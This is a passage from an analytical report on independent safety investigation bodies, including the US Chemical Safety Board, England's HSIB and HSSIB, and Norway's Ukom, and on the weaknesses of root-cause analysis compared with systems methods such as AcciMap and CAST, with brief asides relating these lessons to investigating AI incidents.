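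OSHA had relied on similar figures, directing its inspections towards workplaces with high injury rates. Few of its inspectors had the training to examine a refinery's processes in depth. In 1992 it had cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe, then withdrawn the citation in a settlement. After the explosion it found 301 egregious wilful violations at the refinery, and BP paid a $21 million fine, OSHA's largest at the time. The CSB noted that even then OSHA did not comprehensively inspect any of the other 29 process units.

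### What changed after Texas City

The Board made recommendations before it finished its final report, which took two years. In August 2005 it urged BP to appoint an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries. BP did so, with former Secretary of State James Baker as chair, and in January 2007 the panel reported serious deficiencies at all five. The Board, not the panel, remained responsible for explaining the explosion.

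The Board issued 26 recommendations to nine recipients. By March 2025 it had closed 25 of them successfully, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that writes many of the industry's technical standards, banned lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. It later revised its design guide to require safer equipment than open stacks where a vapour cloud could explode. It also published standards for measuring the risk of major accidents, as distinct from personal injuries, and for limiting working hours. When the Board recommended the standard on working hours, the sector had no federal rules, industry guidelines or voluntary standards on fatigue, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. The Board did not close that recommendation until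 2021.

BP appointed directors to oversee safety at its refineries. OSHA set up a national inspection programme for refineries, which the Chemical Safety Board accepted in 2015, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

The recommendation still open in March 2025, with the status "Open – Unacceptable Response", was also for OSHA. The Board wanted OSHA to require companies to review how mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts would affect safety before making them, as they already must for many technical changes. Eighteen years after the report, the industry had new standards for trailers, stacks and shifts, but OSHA had not acted on the finding about cost-cutting, which the Board considered an underlying cause of the disaster. A rule that lets safety inspectors question a company's budget is likely to meet far more opposition than a trade association's revision of a technical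 standard.

### When a company refuses

BP gave the Board documents and interviews voluntarily, but a former chairperson of the Board wrote of "strong resistance from companies" to some investigations.

The best-known refusal followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed 11 people. Transocean, the rig's owner, did not fully comply with the Board's subpoenas and disputed its authority to investigate. The company's challenge had some basis in the statute, which bars the Board from investigating marine oil spills and makes the NTSB the lead agency for releases related to transport. Transocean also argued that a floating rig was not a "stationary source", the Clean Air Act's term for the sites these provisions cover.

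The government went to court to enforce the Board's subpoenas, and in 2013 a federal judge in Houston ordered Transocean to comply. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the order the next year in *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling*. The court treated the rig as stationary because it had been holding a fixed position over the well. It also held that the oil spill did not remove the Board's authority to investigate the gas release and explosion that preceded it.

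The Board won, but more than four years had passed since the explosion. If a company resists a subpoena, investigators have to wait for the courts to enforce it, and a dispute over the wording of the statute can delay them for years while memories fade.

A second dispute was over what information the Board can subpoena. After a 2015 release, the company involved argued that the Board could demand information only about the cause of that event, and a district judge refused to enforce some of the subpoenas. EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases* reported that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed and confirmed that the Board may also seek information about potential future releases. The Board can therefore ask about hazards that the accident narrowly missed, which may be the worst on the site.

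### Output, delays and results

Since 1998 the Board has sent teams to more than 180 incidents. In fiscal 2025, companies reported 120 incidents to the Board. It sent teams to six of them and published four final reports that year. Those reports took between 365 and 465 days from first deployment.

These times make the Board look slightly faster than it is, because they exclude unfinished investigations. When the fiscal year ended, its investigation of a July 2023 explosion at a Dow plant in Louisiana had been open for more than two years. The Board published its report on a September 2024 fire at a chemical warehouse in Conyers, Georgia, in July 2026, almost 22 months after the fire.

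Delays used to be much worse. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described serious shortcomings at the Board, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Safety Board's Small Budget*. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Recommendations for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (July 2021), 22 labour, environmental, community and scientific groups questioned the Board's ability to carry out its mission. The EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the Board, reviewed it in 2022 and advised it to fill vacancies faster, plan for handing over work when investigators leave, and update its procedures for writing and reviewing reports (Rolfsen, 2022, *Chemical Safety Investigations Impeded*).

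The Board's leaders accepted the criticism. In a statement quoted in Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*, they said they were hiring investigators and had streamlined the review of reports. By their account, the oldest unfinished investigations dated from 2016, and the Board cleared the backlog in December 2023. It published 22 final reports over about three years. The recovery suggests that much of the delay came from staffing and internal procedure, which an agency can fix. But for several years, companies and regulators lacked findings they could have used.

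The Board has issued 1,054 recommendations and closed 927 of them (88%), according to a recent count on the CSB website. The closed recommendations include some that recipients did not satisfactorily carry out. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Statistics* gives a breakdown for January 2017, when the Board had closed 599 recommendations. In 523 of those cases (87%), the recipient had done what the Board asked, found an acceptable alternative or gone further. Those 523 were 66% of all the recommendations issued by then, many of which were still open.

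The record looks worse in other years, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022). The report covers 156 recommendations that the Board closed between October 2014 and September 2019. It classes 45 of them (29%) as unimplemented, because recipients had refused or not answered, or because later events had made the advice irrelevant. Even successful recommendations can take a very long time. For example, *Chemical Processing* reported that the Board did not finish closing the recommendations from one 2001 accident until fiscal 2024.

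For the same follow-up report, staff checked whether companies were still doing what they had promised after the Board stopped monitoring them. They sent questionnaires about 22 recommendations and got answers on 18, of which 15 were still in effect. In at least one of the other cases, the plant had closed. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because recipients reported on themselves, and Chevron, which had received four of the 22 recommendations, declined to take part.

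Like the NTSB's count, these figures do not show how many accidents the Board has prevented. Its staff wrote that they had not designed the follow-up to measure impact and lacked reliable figures on how often chemical accidents happened. At the time they relied on a database drawn from news reports, which they described as often inaccurate. Companies have had to report serious releases directly to the Board since 2020, so a trend may eventually become visible, but it would be hard to separate the Board's influence from the effects of new equipment, plant closures and regulation.

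The Board's advice may have influenced safety practices at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. After the refinery exploded in 2018, investigators learned that it had moved its contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and had required blast-resistant trailers during maintenance shutdowns since 2013. The Board had called for this kind of change after the explosion at Texas City, but the refinery may have moved its trailers before that explosion, so the Board's advice may not have prompted the move.

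## How do hospital safety investigators work?

England's hospitals got a national safety investigator in April 2017, about a century after aviation and 19 years after the American chemical industry. This was partly because harm in hospitals is harder to notice. Everyone near Texas City knew the refinery had exploded, but a hospital harms one patient at a time, usually someone who was already ill, and often only the ward staff know. Such harm is also too common for a national team to investigate every case. In Australia alone, hundreds of thousands of hospital admissions a year involve an adverse event, according to *Investigating the investigations*. Health services therefore left each case to the hospital where it occurred.

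Macrae and Vincent (2014), in *Learning from failure*, proposed an independent centre to coordinate investigations of medical errors and system failures, as other high-risk industries do. In Medical Xpress' *Independent safety investigation needed in the NHS* (2014), Macrae argued that none of the National Health Service's (NHS) existing ways of investigating harm had the remit, capacity or authority to routinely spread lessons across the whole service. For example, a hospital that traced an overdose to a confusing display on a drug pump could warn its own nurses, but it could not redesign the pump, and nurses at other hospitals would probably never hear about the problem.

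A later national programme, in which NHS hospital organisations reported what they had learned from patients' deaths, suggests that lessons spread poorly. *NHS 'Learning from Deaths' reports* analysed the first year's reports. Most organisations described lessons, but the actions they proposed were usually vague, and earlier inquiries and reports had already identified most of the problems. Staff had monitored patients poorly, had not recognised that patients were deteriorating, or had not passed information to other services.

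### From branch to statutory body

After a parliamentary committee's inquiry in 2015, the government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB). It placed the branch under NHS Improvement, which regulated hospitals, and later under NHS England, which runs the service. Macrae and other safety experts regarded this as a stopgap. They called for a law to make HSIB fully independent, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported a month before it opened. Parliament passed one in 2022, but HSIB remained part of the service it investigated until the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced it on 1 October 2023, six and a half years after HSIB opened.

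The Health and Care Act 2022 gives HSSIB powers much like those of the US Chemical Safety Board. Its investigators can enter and inspect premises, remove documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions or supply information. Anyone who intentionally obstructs them, or refuses to comply without a reasonable excuse, commits an offence and can be fined. The Act also requires replies from more recipients than the American statute, which obliges only two federal officials to answer the Board's recommendations. In England, the recipient of a recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline and say what it intends to do, but HSSIB cannot require it to do anything more.

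HSSIB investigates safety concerns in the NHS, and in private health care where the lessons could help the NHS. HSSIB's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) puts its government funding at £5.8 million, roughly half the Chemical Safety Board's budget. HSSIB employed 52 people on average, equivalent to about 45 full-time staff, and spent more than four-fifths of the money on their pay and pensions. Some investigators came from aviation, rail and defence, while others had worked in health care, engineering, psychology or law.

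HSSIB is small and can take on very few cases. It published 19 reports in the year to March 2025 and 16 the year after (HSSIB, 2026). It therefore also teaches people who investigate incidents in their own hospitals. These courses may well reach more wards than the reports do, and nearly 8,700 people enrolled on the main one in 2024/25. That course covers the systems approach, which explains an event by how people, technology, organisations and rules interacted.

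Norway has a similar body, the National Investigation Board for Health and Care Services (Ukom), which started work in 2019 and also looks for lessons without deciding who was to blame. Its remit covers care services such as nursing homes as well as hospitals, so it can follow a patient who moves between them, whereas HSSIB's remit is limited to health care. *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety* suggests that Ukom is probably struggling with independence, the choice of cases, method and staffing, as its English counterpart is. The researchers studied only the English body, so this is an expectation based on investigation agencies in other industries.

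### From one patient to a national risk

HSIB's national investigations typically started from a "reference event", which a patient or someone in the NHS might report or HSIB's own analysts might find. Investigators went to the hospital, collected its policies and interviewed staff. One investigator told researchers that staff relaxed when they heard that HSIB was not a regulator, and soon noticed the difference because nearly all the questions were about the system they worked in. The 2022 Act now also protects what staff tell investigators, with exceptions.

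Once investigators understood how the patient in the reference event had come to harm, they looked for conditions in the wider health service that could harm others, such as equipment design, staffing levels or national guidance. They addressed their recommendations to the bodies that could change those conditions. In the invented case of the dosing tool, after investigating the ward, they would look at other hospitals that used the tool.

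HSIB found it difficult to draw lessons for the whole country from events at single hospitals. For the study of HSIB's early years, researchers interviewed 33 people between June 2019 and February 2021, including 19 HSIB staff. Investigators were not always sure why HSIB had picked a particular event or whether it represented a common problem. They had no agreed way of drawing national lessons from it, and some described relying on intuition and "hunches". A deep study of one event also risked merely repeating the hospital's own investigation.

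These are serious criticisms, because a recommendation to a national body can create work for every hospital in England. If the event behind it was a fluke, all those hospitals will spend time on the wrong problem. HSIB responded by setting up a panel of clinical and safety specialists to define the purpose of each investigation, and by having its analysts check other data to see whether an event was part of a pattern.

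HSSIB has since moved away from reference events. It now rates a proposed subject as minor, moderate or major on four criteria: how much harm the problem does, how widespread it is, whether it is linked to health inequalities, and how likely an investigation is to lead to improvement. A problem in a single hospital rates as minor for scale, however badly it injured the patient. The dosing error would rate higher if other hospitals had installed the same update, but HSSIB might have to start investigating to find that out.

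Many HSSIB investigations now start from a theme. In September 2026, for example, *Improving surgical safety through reporting, monitoring and learning* (Mitchell, 2026) announced an investigation into how the NHS monitors the safety of surgery and whether the information reaches people who can use it. The largest set of investigations so far concerned mental health wards, which the health secretary directed HSSIB to investigate in 2023. Investigators visited more than 40 care areas run by 30 providers and spoke to over 100 patients, relatives and carers, some in focus groups run by the charity Mind. HSSIB published four reports between October 2024 and January 2025, with 17 recommendations.

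HSSIB's findings came from 30 providers, so they can't be dismissed as one hospital's bad luck. The common themes were that patients and families often felt unheard, that many wards were unsuitable for recovery, and that services did not work together well. All of this is probably true, but it is much less specific than the Texas City findings, which explained why an operator left a valve closed for three hours. The researchers who studied HSIB propose a middle course, in which one investigation connects several reference events involving the same risk. This would keep the detail of individual cases and also show which of their causes recur.

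### Disagreements over method

HSIB hired from very different professions, and in its early years it had no standard way of investigating. Staff described a "tool-bag" of techniques, which they chose partly based on what they had used in previous jobs. Many came from transport, and one staff member had found no evidence that any of them worked better than another, especially in health care. Some investigations also began with little planning about whom to interview or what data to collect. A person at one hospital recalled that the investigators "just turned up", met staff in a room and asked for some documents.

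HSIB formed a group to compare methods, but not everyone wanted a standard one. One staff member worried that if HSIB published its model, critics would say a different model would have produced a different result. This is a better reason to publish the method than to hide it, because if the choice of method can change the findings, the hospitals and national bodies that have to act on them should know which one the investigators used.

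Staffing also caused problems. At first HSIB assigned investigations by what staff called a taxi rank, in which the next available person led the next case whether or not they knew the subject. It soon began matching people to cases instead. Friction between staff from different backgrounds was harder to resolve. Staff from health care knew how wards worked, while those from other industries knew more about investigating but sometimes disregarded how complicated hospitals were. But one outside interviewee valued the non-clinicians because they noticed "ridiculous inconsistencies" that people in health care had long taken for granted.

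In 2022, a review of HSIB's leadership and culture by the King's Fund, a health research charity, found disunity. Although HSIB asked nurses and doctors to speak openly about their mistakes, two of its own staff who took part in the interview study would not let the researchers record them because they feared being identified.

The researchers report that HSSIB has since introduced a standard process, more quality checks and better planning. They may well be right, but HSSIB's chief executive co-authored the study, and the evidence for these changes comes from continuing contact with HSSIB rather than new interviews. The study's criticisms are more persuasive because HSIB's leaders helped design the study and had little reason to want criticism included.

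### Emergency calls from prisons

In 2024 HSSIB published a report on how ambulance services respond to emergencies in prisons. The investigators visited prisons across England but expected difficulty getting prisoners' own accounts, so they asked a specialist patient advocacy group to interview them. The group spoke to 120 prisoners about all aspects of prison health care, and HSSIB used the interviews in this and other investigations.

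The investigators found that ambulance crews were losing significant time to 999 calls from prisons that were then cancelled or turned out not to be serious emergencies. This also put people outside prison at risk, because they might wait longer for an ambulance. A prison can reduce the number of calls its staff make but does not see what happens to the ambulances, while the ambulance service does see this but has no say in how prison officers decide when to call. The two had no formal way to raise concerns with each other or review the risk together.

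HSSIB recommended that the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives work with the prison service. In response, the two organisations agreed on national and regional contacts and linked the managers of groups of prisons with the directors of ambulance operations. They also have a partnership agreement.

The case shows what an outside investigator can do, because the problem lay between two organisations and neither could have fixed it alone. HSSIB counts it as a success, and the recipients did what HSSIB asked. But the aim was to reduce unnecessary ambulance trips to prisons, and an agreement to talk is only a step towards that. The ambulance services presumably log cancelled calls, so someone could compare the numbers before and after the agreement.

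Before it publishes a report, HSSIB also discusses possible recommendations with safety leads and policymakers at national organisations and circulates drafts for comment. The mental health chair at a royal college (a professional body in health care) described reviewing a document several times while HSSIB was preparing it. Such consultation probably makes recommendations more practical, but it also gives future recipients a chance to soften them. OpenAI similarly commented on METR's drafts, but HSSIB, unlike METR, can return to a hospital even if the hospital disliked its last report.

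### Maternity: investigating every case

HSIB also ran a maternity programme, which investigated every qualifying incident reported by maternity services in England rather than choosing a few events of national significance. Its investigations replaced the hospitals' own. When HSSIB opened in 2023, the maternity investigators moved to the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, rather than joining HSSIB.

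Investigating every case avoids relying on a reference event that may be unrepresentative. After a few hundred cases, investigators can count how often a factor appears instead of guessing whether it is common. Families get an investigation whether or not their case is of national interest, and the hospital where the harm happened does not investigate itself. But such a programme needs far more investigators, and they have less time to examine the role of a manufacturer or ministry in any one case. Hospital staff may also lose practice at investigating, although the hospital still has to make the resulting changes.

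It is hard to say which model has served people better. The interview study deliberately left out the maternity programme, so its criticisms of HSIB's methods may not apply there. The study also apparently included no patients or relatives, though it included charities and advocacy groups.

HSSIB's annual report quotes satisfied patients who took part in its national investigations. One said that the investigators had explained each step and taken as long as necessary. Another felt that their comments had helped a report describe trans people's experiences accurately. Staff train for these interviews, partly because trauma can affect what people remember and how they behave. The comments suggest that the training helps, but HSSIB chose them for its own annual report and is unlikely to have included angry ones.

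### Too many recommendations

When the researchers interviewed people about HSIB, nobody had clear responsibility for checking whether its recommendations had any effect. Several interviewees from outside HSIB thought this limited its influence. One called it a real weakness of the system, and another said that HSIB needed a connection to "the engine that drives improvements", but that the engine was poorly defined. In 2025 HSIB's successor, HSSIB, was still developing a database of its recommendations. The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, votes on the status of each recommendation until the board closes it.

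By then the annual report listed 310 recommendations to 61 organisations, probably including HSIB's recommendations. HSSIB's *Patient safety investigations* names recipients ranging from government departments and regulators to the British Standards Institution and the International Glaucoma Association. HSSIB is one of many bodies that tell the NHS what to change.

A group of national organisations, chaired by HSSIB's chief executive, published *Recommendations but no action* in September 2024. The group concluded that the health service could not handle the number of recommendations it received, especially under its current pressures. Many recommendations duplicated one another, and their quality varied. When nobody acts on them, the same incidents recur, and patients and families who took part in an investigation lose trust. The group proposed making recommendations easier to see in one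 place so that organisations could find common themes and avoid duplication.

HSSIB's chair, Ted Baker, says the lesson from other industries is that effective investigation bodies issue a few powerful recommendations and national regulators put them into practice. HSSIB seems to be moving in that direction. Its 16 reports in 2025/26 contained only 20 recommendations. But the number may matter less than Baker suggests. The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board issued dozens of recommendations after the Washington collision and Texas City, but sent them to a few recipients with clear authority over the problem. Health care has few organisations with such authority, and a national body that accepts a recommendation may still depend on hundreds of hospitals to carry it out.

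There is little evidence on whether this work makes patients safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that an independent member of HSIB's advisory panel conceded that the benefits of HSIB's approach were untested, and adds that better investigations do not guarantee safer care. There is also little research on hospitals' own investigations. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025), a review of how NHS organisations handled incidents before a new national framework replaced the old one, found only 19 articles to include.

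Surgical complications, falls, medication errors and pressure ulcers recur year after year in many countries, according to *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, and HSSIB's chief executive says that its investigators see the same types of incident "time and time again". This doesn't prove that the investigations have failed, because a body that makes 20 recommendations a year could be right every time and still have no visible effect on the national rate of falls. HSSIB therefore has to show its effect one subject at a time.

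HSSIB has begun to assess the impact of its recommendations. A pilot covered 49 recommendations, made to 20 national bodies in 11 reports, and HSSIB is using the results to change how it runs investigations. It also publishes individual successes, though some are more convincing than others. In October 2023 it pointed out that the contract for family doctors did not require practices to let patients keep seeing the same doctor, and recommended that the government look at changing this. In December 2024 the government announced plans to "bring back the family doctor", and HSSIB describes its recommendation as crucial supporting evidence. But the governing party had already promised this in its election manifesto, so HSSIB may have supplied an argument for a decision that ministers had already made.

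HSSIB's most concrete claim concerns aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery that kills quickly and that doctors can easily miss. In July 2026, it reported that better diagnosis was helping more than 300 additional patients a year get life-saving treatment. HSSIB did not separate its own contribution from that of the doctors and hospitals who made the improvements, and doing so would be difficult. But others can check the figure against hospital records, and HSSIB can't offer a similarly checkable outcome for most of its recommendations.

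## What is wrong with root-cause analysis, and what can replace it?

Hospitals usually investigate their own incidents with root-cause analysis, a family of methods that includes the logic tree the Chemical Safety Board drew for Texas City. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a root-cause analysis after the most serious incidents, according to *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017). *Investigating the investigations* reports that root-cause analysis remains the main method in Australia and internationally. But critics argue that hospitals learn little from it, and England stopped requiring it in 2022. An AI investigation body and developers that review their own incidents would also have to choose a method.

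### From timeline to action plan

At the American hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied, someone from the quality office led each analysis, with a team of six to eight people that included senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team met once or twice, usually interviewed the staff concerned, and settled the final report by email and telephone. The process took 30 to 60 days.

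Such a team first collects records and interviews and arranges the events in a timeline. It then works backwards from the harm, often by asking "why?" about five times, a technique called the five whys. To avoid following a single line of questions, the team may also draw a fishbone diagram. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program*, a study of a fall-prevention course, describes how to combine the two. The team chooses categories of possible causes as the bones, then asks "why?" repeatedly along each one. In a hospital, the bones might be staff, equipment, procedures and surroundings. The team treats the causes it reaches at the end of each line of questions as the roots and writes an action plan to remove them.

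The findings of a root-cause analysis depend heavily on the questions investigators ask, as an invented case shows. A nurse on a night shift needs salt water to flush a patient's drip. She takes an ampoule (a small sealed container holding one dose) from the tray where the ward keeps its salt water, and injects the contents. The ampoule held concentrated potassium, which stops the patient's heart. The ward team restarts it. Two teams investigate, and each asks "why?" five times.

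| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did the heart stop? The nurse injected potassium. | The same answer |
| 2 | Why? She took the wrong ampoule from the tray. | The same answer |
| 3 | Why? She did not read the label. | Why was potassium in that tray? A colleague put it there while restocking. |
| 4 | Why? She trusted the tray and skipped the second nurse's check. | Why? The two ampoules look almost identical. |
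| 5 | Why? She had missed the yearly medicines training. | Why? The pharmacy had changed supplier. |
| "Root cause" | A gap in training | A change of supplier |
| Action | Retrain the nurses | Compare new ampoules with existing stock before buying |

Every answer in the table could be true. If the first team had asked once more, it might have learned that the ward cancelled the training because it was short of nurses, and it would have named staffing as the root cause. If the second team had stopped at its third answer, it would have blamed the colleague who restocked the tray. The technique has no rule for choosing which line of questions to follow or when to stop.

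Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, does the same exercise with a drug given to the wrong patient. One chain ends at the poor design of a wristband printer, another at a belief that "non-clinical" equipment does not affect safety, and another at a ward culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram contains more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 pathways, so a team that acts on one root cause addresses less than 3% of them. That percentage is a little artificial because some of the 75 surely matter far more than others, but a team that has followed only one pathway can't know whether it picked an important one.

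Card also disputes the assumption that the last "why" is the best place to act. A device that stopped nurses from giving a drug until they had checked the patient's wristband would prevent a repeat, whatever was wrong with the printer. In the ampoule case, the hospital could likewise take concentrated potassium off the ward. This would protect patients better than a new purchasing rule, although it deals with a cause near the start of the chain.

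The five whys came from Toyota's car factories, and trainers often teach them with a story about the Washington Monument. In the story, the harsh chemicals used to clean off pigeon droppings were wearing away the stone. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came for the evening lights, so the solution was to turn on the lights an hour later. Card reports that the real events took place at the Lincoln Memorial and did not involve pigeons. Turning on the lights later did cut the number of midges by about 85%, but tourists who had travelled a long way to photograph the memorial complained every day, and the lights went back to their old schedule.

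England's health service used to promote the "five whys" technique. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) now recommends it only for a "very superficial review of a simple problem" and warns against relying on it to find the causes of an incident in a complex system.

### Why the same incident happens again

A surgical team at a large hospital put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The hospital's root-cause analysis found that two lenses had been in the room, one of them brought in by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, ran a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital selected the wrong lens and implanted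 it in another patient.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) uses this real case to introduce eight weaknesses in how health services apply the method. The first is its name, which suggests that an incident has one root, or at most a few. Timelines and the five whys strengthen that impression by encouraging a simple story in which one event leads to the next. Investigators then overlook conditions that did harm only in combination, such as identical ampoules and a dim medicine room.

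The investigations are also often poor. In aviation, investigators are specialists who know how to interview witnesses and analyse data, but hospitals usually give the work to local staff. They must reconstruct events from incomplete records and the accounts of colleagues who may not want to talk. Not all of them speak to the patient's family. *It's time to step it up*, a 2020 paper on what health care could learn from safety science, adds that teams tend to seize on the first factor they find, such as a skipped procedure. They also rely on interviews and meetings, so they may never watch people do the job.

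Peerally and colleagues call their next problem "political hijack". Hospital investigators have a deadline, 60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States when the article appeared, and finishing the report can become the goal. They work for the organisation they are investigating and must get along with the same colleagues afterwards. They may therefore stop at a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes their managers cannot or will not fix. Hindsight makes this easier. Once everyone knows that the ampoule contained potassium, reading the label seems obvious, even if the nurse had flushed hundreds of drips from that tray without trouble.

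The remedies from root-cause analysis tend to be reminders and new paperwork, and some create new risks. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the remedies. Staff who reported an incident often never hear the outcome, and each hospital studies its own cases one at a time. A hospital with one drug mix-up might reasonably blame bad luck, but someone who compared fifty mix-ups across the country might see that most involved the same two ampoules.

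Confusion about blame makes staff less willing to talk. Hospitals say they don't blame people, but nurses can see that disciplinary panels and courts carry on as before. Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to keep accountability but state clearly who investigates for learning, who judges conduct, and when one should refer a case to the other.

The last objection is that many organisations contribute to an incident but none is responsible for all of it. A hospital can't redesign a supplier's label, for example, so its report recommends something the hospital can do itself, and the label stays the same. A hospital that uses an AI tool would be in the same position, since it can't retrain the developer's model.

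The article's argument rests on one case and a reading of the literature, so it does not establish how common each weakness is. Several of the eight weaknesses, such as tight deadlines, untrained investigators and awkward relations with colleagues, would weaken any other method just as easily, however sophisticated, so a hospital that changes only its diagrams should not expect much better results.

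### From retraining to redesign

Safety engineers rank remedies by how much they depend on people behaving perfectly. The best remove the hazard, the next best put a physical guard in front of it, and the weakest warn people about it. Researchers who study hospitals often use a version of this ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which sorts actions into strong, medium and weak. One strong action in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* is changing an electronic record so that only a senior doctor can authorise different criteria for an emergency call. A medium one is reviewing how a ward runs its safety meetings, and a weak one is training.

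For the ampoule, a poster or refresher course would be weak, because it works only if every nurse remembers it on every shift. Separate, standardised storage for potassium would probably count as medium, since someone can still put an ampoule in the wrong drawer. Taking concentrated potassium off the ward and supplying it ready-diluted would be strong, because a tired nurse could no longer pick it up by mistake. The same ranking applies to AI agents. An instruction to stay inside a sandbox is like the poster, while a sandbox with no internet connection is a physical guard.

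Kellogg and colleagues used this idea to examine 302 root-cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State did between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the hospital proposed no action. In the other 106, the most common proposals were training (20%), changing a process (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). These shares are approximate, because the article gives the total number of proposals as 731 in its abstract and 499 in its results section. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and recommended emphasising it again at staff meetings.

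Surgeons at this hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed every case. Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repeated errors to poor remedies. They may be right, but the surgeons performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody can tell how many more objects they would have left behind without the analyses.

A larger study found a similar pattern. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) examined all 227 analyses of the most serious incidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert rated 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 165 of the analyses (72%) had no strong recommendation. Recommendations were weaker still in Hong Kong's public hospitals, where *Our first review* (Kwok,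 Mah and Pang, 2020) covered 214 analyses from 2016 to 2018 and rated about 2% of the recommendations as strong and 82% as weak.

Hospitals in three countries probably settled on training and policy reminders because these are easy to carry out. Managers can order a training session within a week at little cost and then truthfully report the action as complete, whereas redesigning equipment takes money and often another organisation's consent.

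However, all three studies rated recommendations by type, and none measured whether strong ones prevented more harm. A strong remedy might fail in a hospital, and some training might work well, although the ranking has a good record in the industries it comes from and the reasoning behind it is persuasive. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* reviewed 11 articles on local hospital investigations and found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of the articles, managers judged that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made them worse. This figure deserves little weight because the managers were judging changes in their own hospitals.

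Other researchers had noticed the gap much earlier. Kellogg and colleagues state that no robust literature shows root-cause analysis to be effective, and they cite in support a 2008 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost. By 2008, American hospitals had been required to use the method for 11 years.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of root-cause analysis mostly accept these findings but blame how hospitals carry out the method. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, convened a panel of specialists to repair it. The foundation's *RCA2* (2015) adds a second A, for "action", to the usual initials. The panel agreed that the old name was misleading because it implied a single cause and mentioned only analysis, but kept most of it because hospitals were used to it and a new name might confuse them.

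Under RCA2, a hospital chooses which incidents to investigate by risk, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. This includes near misses, which happen 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they foreshadow. If someone had noticed the potassium in the tray in time, the hospital would investigate much as it would if the patient's heart had stopped.

The review begins within 72 hours. A team of four to six people does the work during their normal hours, and at least one must be unfamiliar with the process under review. The team interviews the people involved in the incident but doesn't include them as members, because they may steer the discussion away from their own part in it or feel so guilty that they demand excessive precautions. The team must not use its findings to discipline anyone. If it discovers a crime, abuse or a deliberately unsafe act, it passes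 the case to managers, who deal with it separately.

The team then looks for strong or medium actions and decides how to measure whether each one worked. The hospital's leaders approve the actions and check on them later. The panel writes that unless someone carries out the actions and measures their success, the exercise "will have been a waste of time and resources".

These rules answer many of the criticisms. They would stop a team from responding to a near-fatal injection with only a poster, and they make someone responsible for checking whether the remedy worked. The Texas City investigation also supports the defence of root-cause analysis, because it used a form of the method and looked beyond the operator's actions.

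Peerally and colleagues partly agree with the defenders of root-cause analysis. They think it has value, but that health services copied it from other industries without copying what made it work there, including professional investigators. Card would drop the five whys but keep tree diagrams. This seems the fairest verdict on the techniques. But a method that only specialists use well is a poor one to impose on the thousands of people in hospitals who use it occasionally. RCA2 tries to address this problem with clear rules, but the case for it rests on its panel's judgement. The panel could cite no trial showing that hospitals using RCA2 have fewer repeat incidents.

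### AcciMap, CAST and SEIPS

The main alternatives take the systems approach. One is AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s. Investigators divide a page into rows, with government at the top, then regulators, the company, its managers, the staff, and the equipment and surroundings. They place each decision or condition in its row and draw arrows to show what influenced what. An empty row shows where nobody has looked. If the METR investigators had mapped the attack on Hugging Face this way, the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI would have filled the bottom rows and left those for managers and regulators almost blank.

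Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). Card lists it among the methods hospitals should consider instead of the five whys. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators first state what the system was supposed to prevent. They then map the people and organisations that were supposed to help prevent it, the instructions each could give, and the information each received. They also work out what each was responsible for, what each did, and why that made sense given what each knew.

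In the ampoule case, the hospital was supposed to ensure that nobody injected undiluted potassium into a vein. The nurse was the last control, and only the label could have warned her, but it looked like the one she expected. The pharmacy controlled which ampoules came into the hospital and knew about the new supplier, but it didn't know that the ward kept the two products side by side. The ward manager decided where to keep them and had heard about two earlier mix-ups that nurses caught in time, but had no way to tell the pharmacy. The medicines regulator had approved the label, perhaps without comparing it with the label on another company's salt water.

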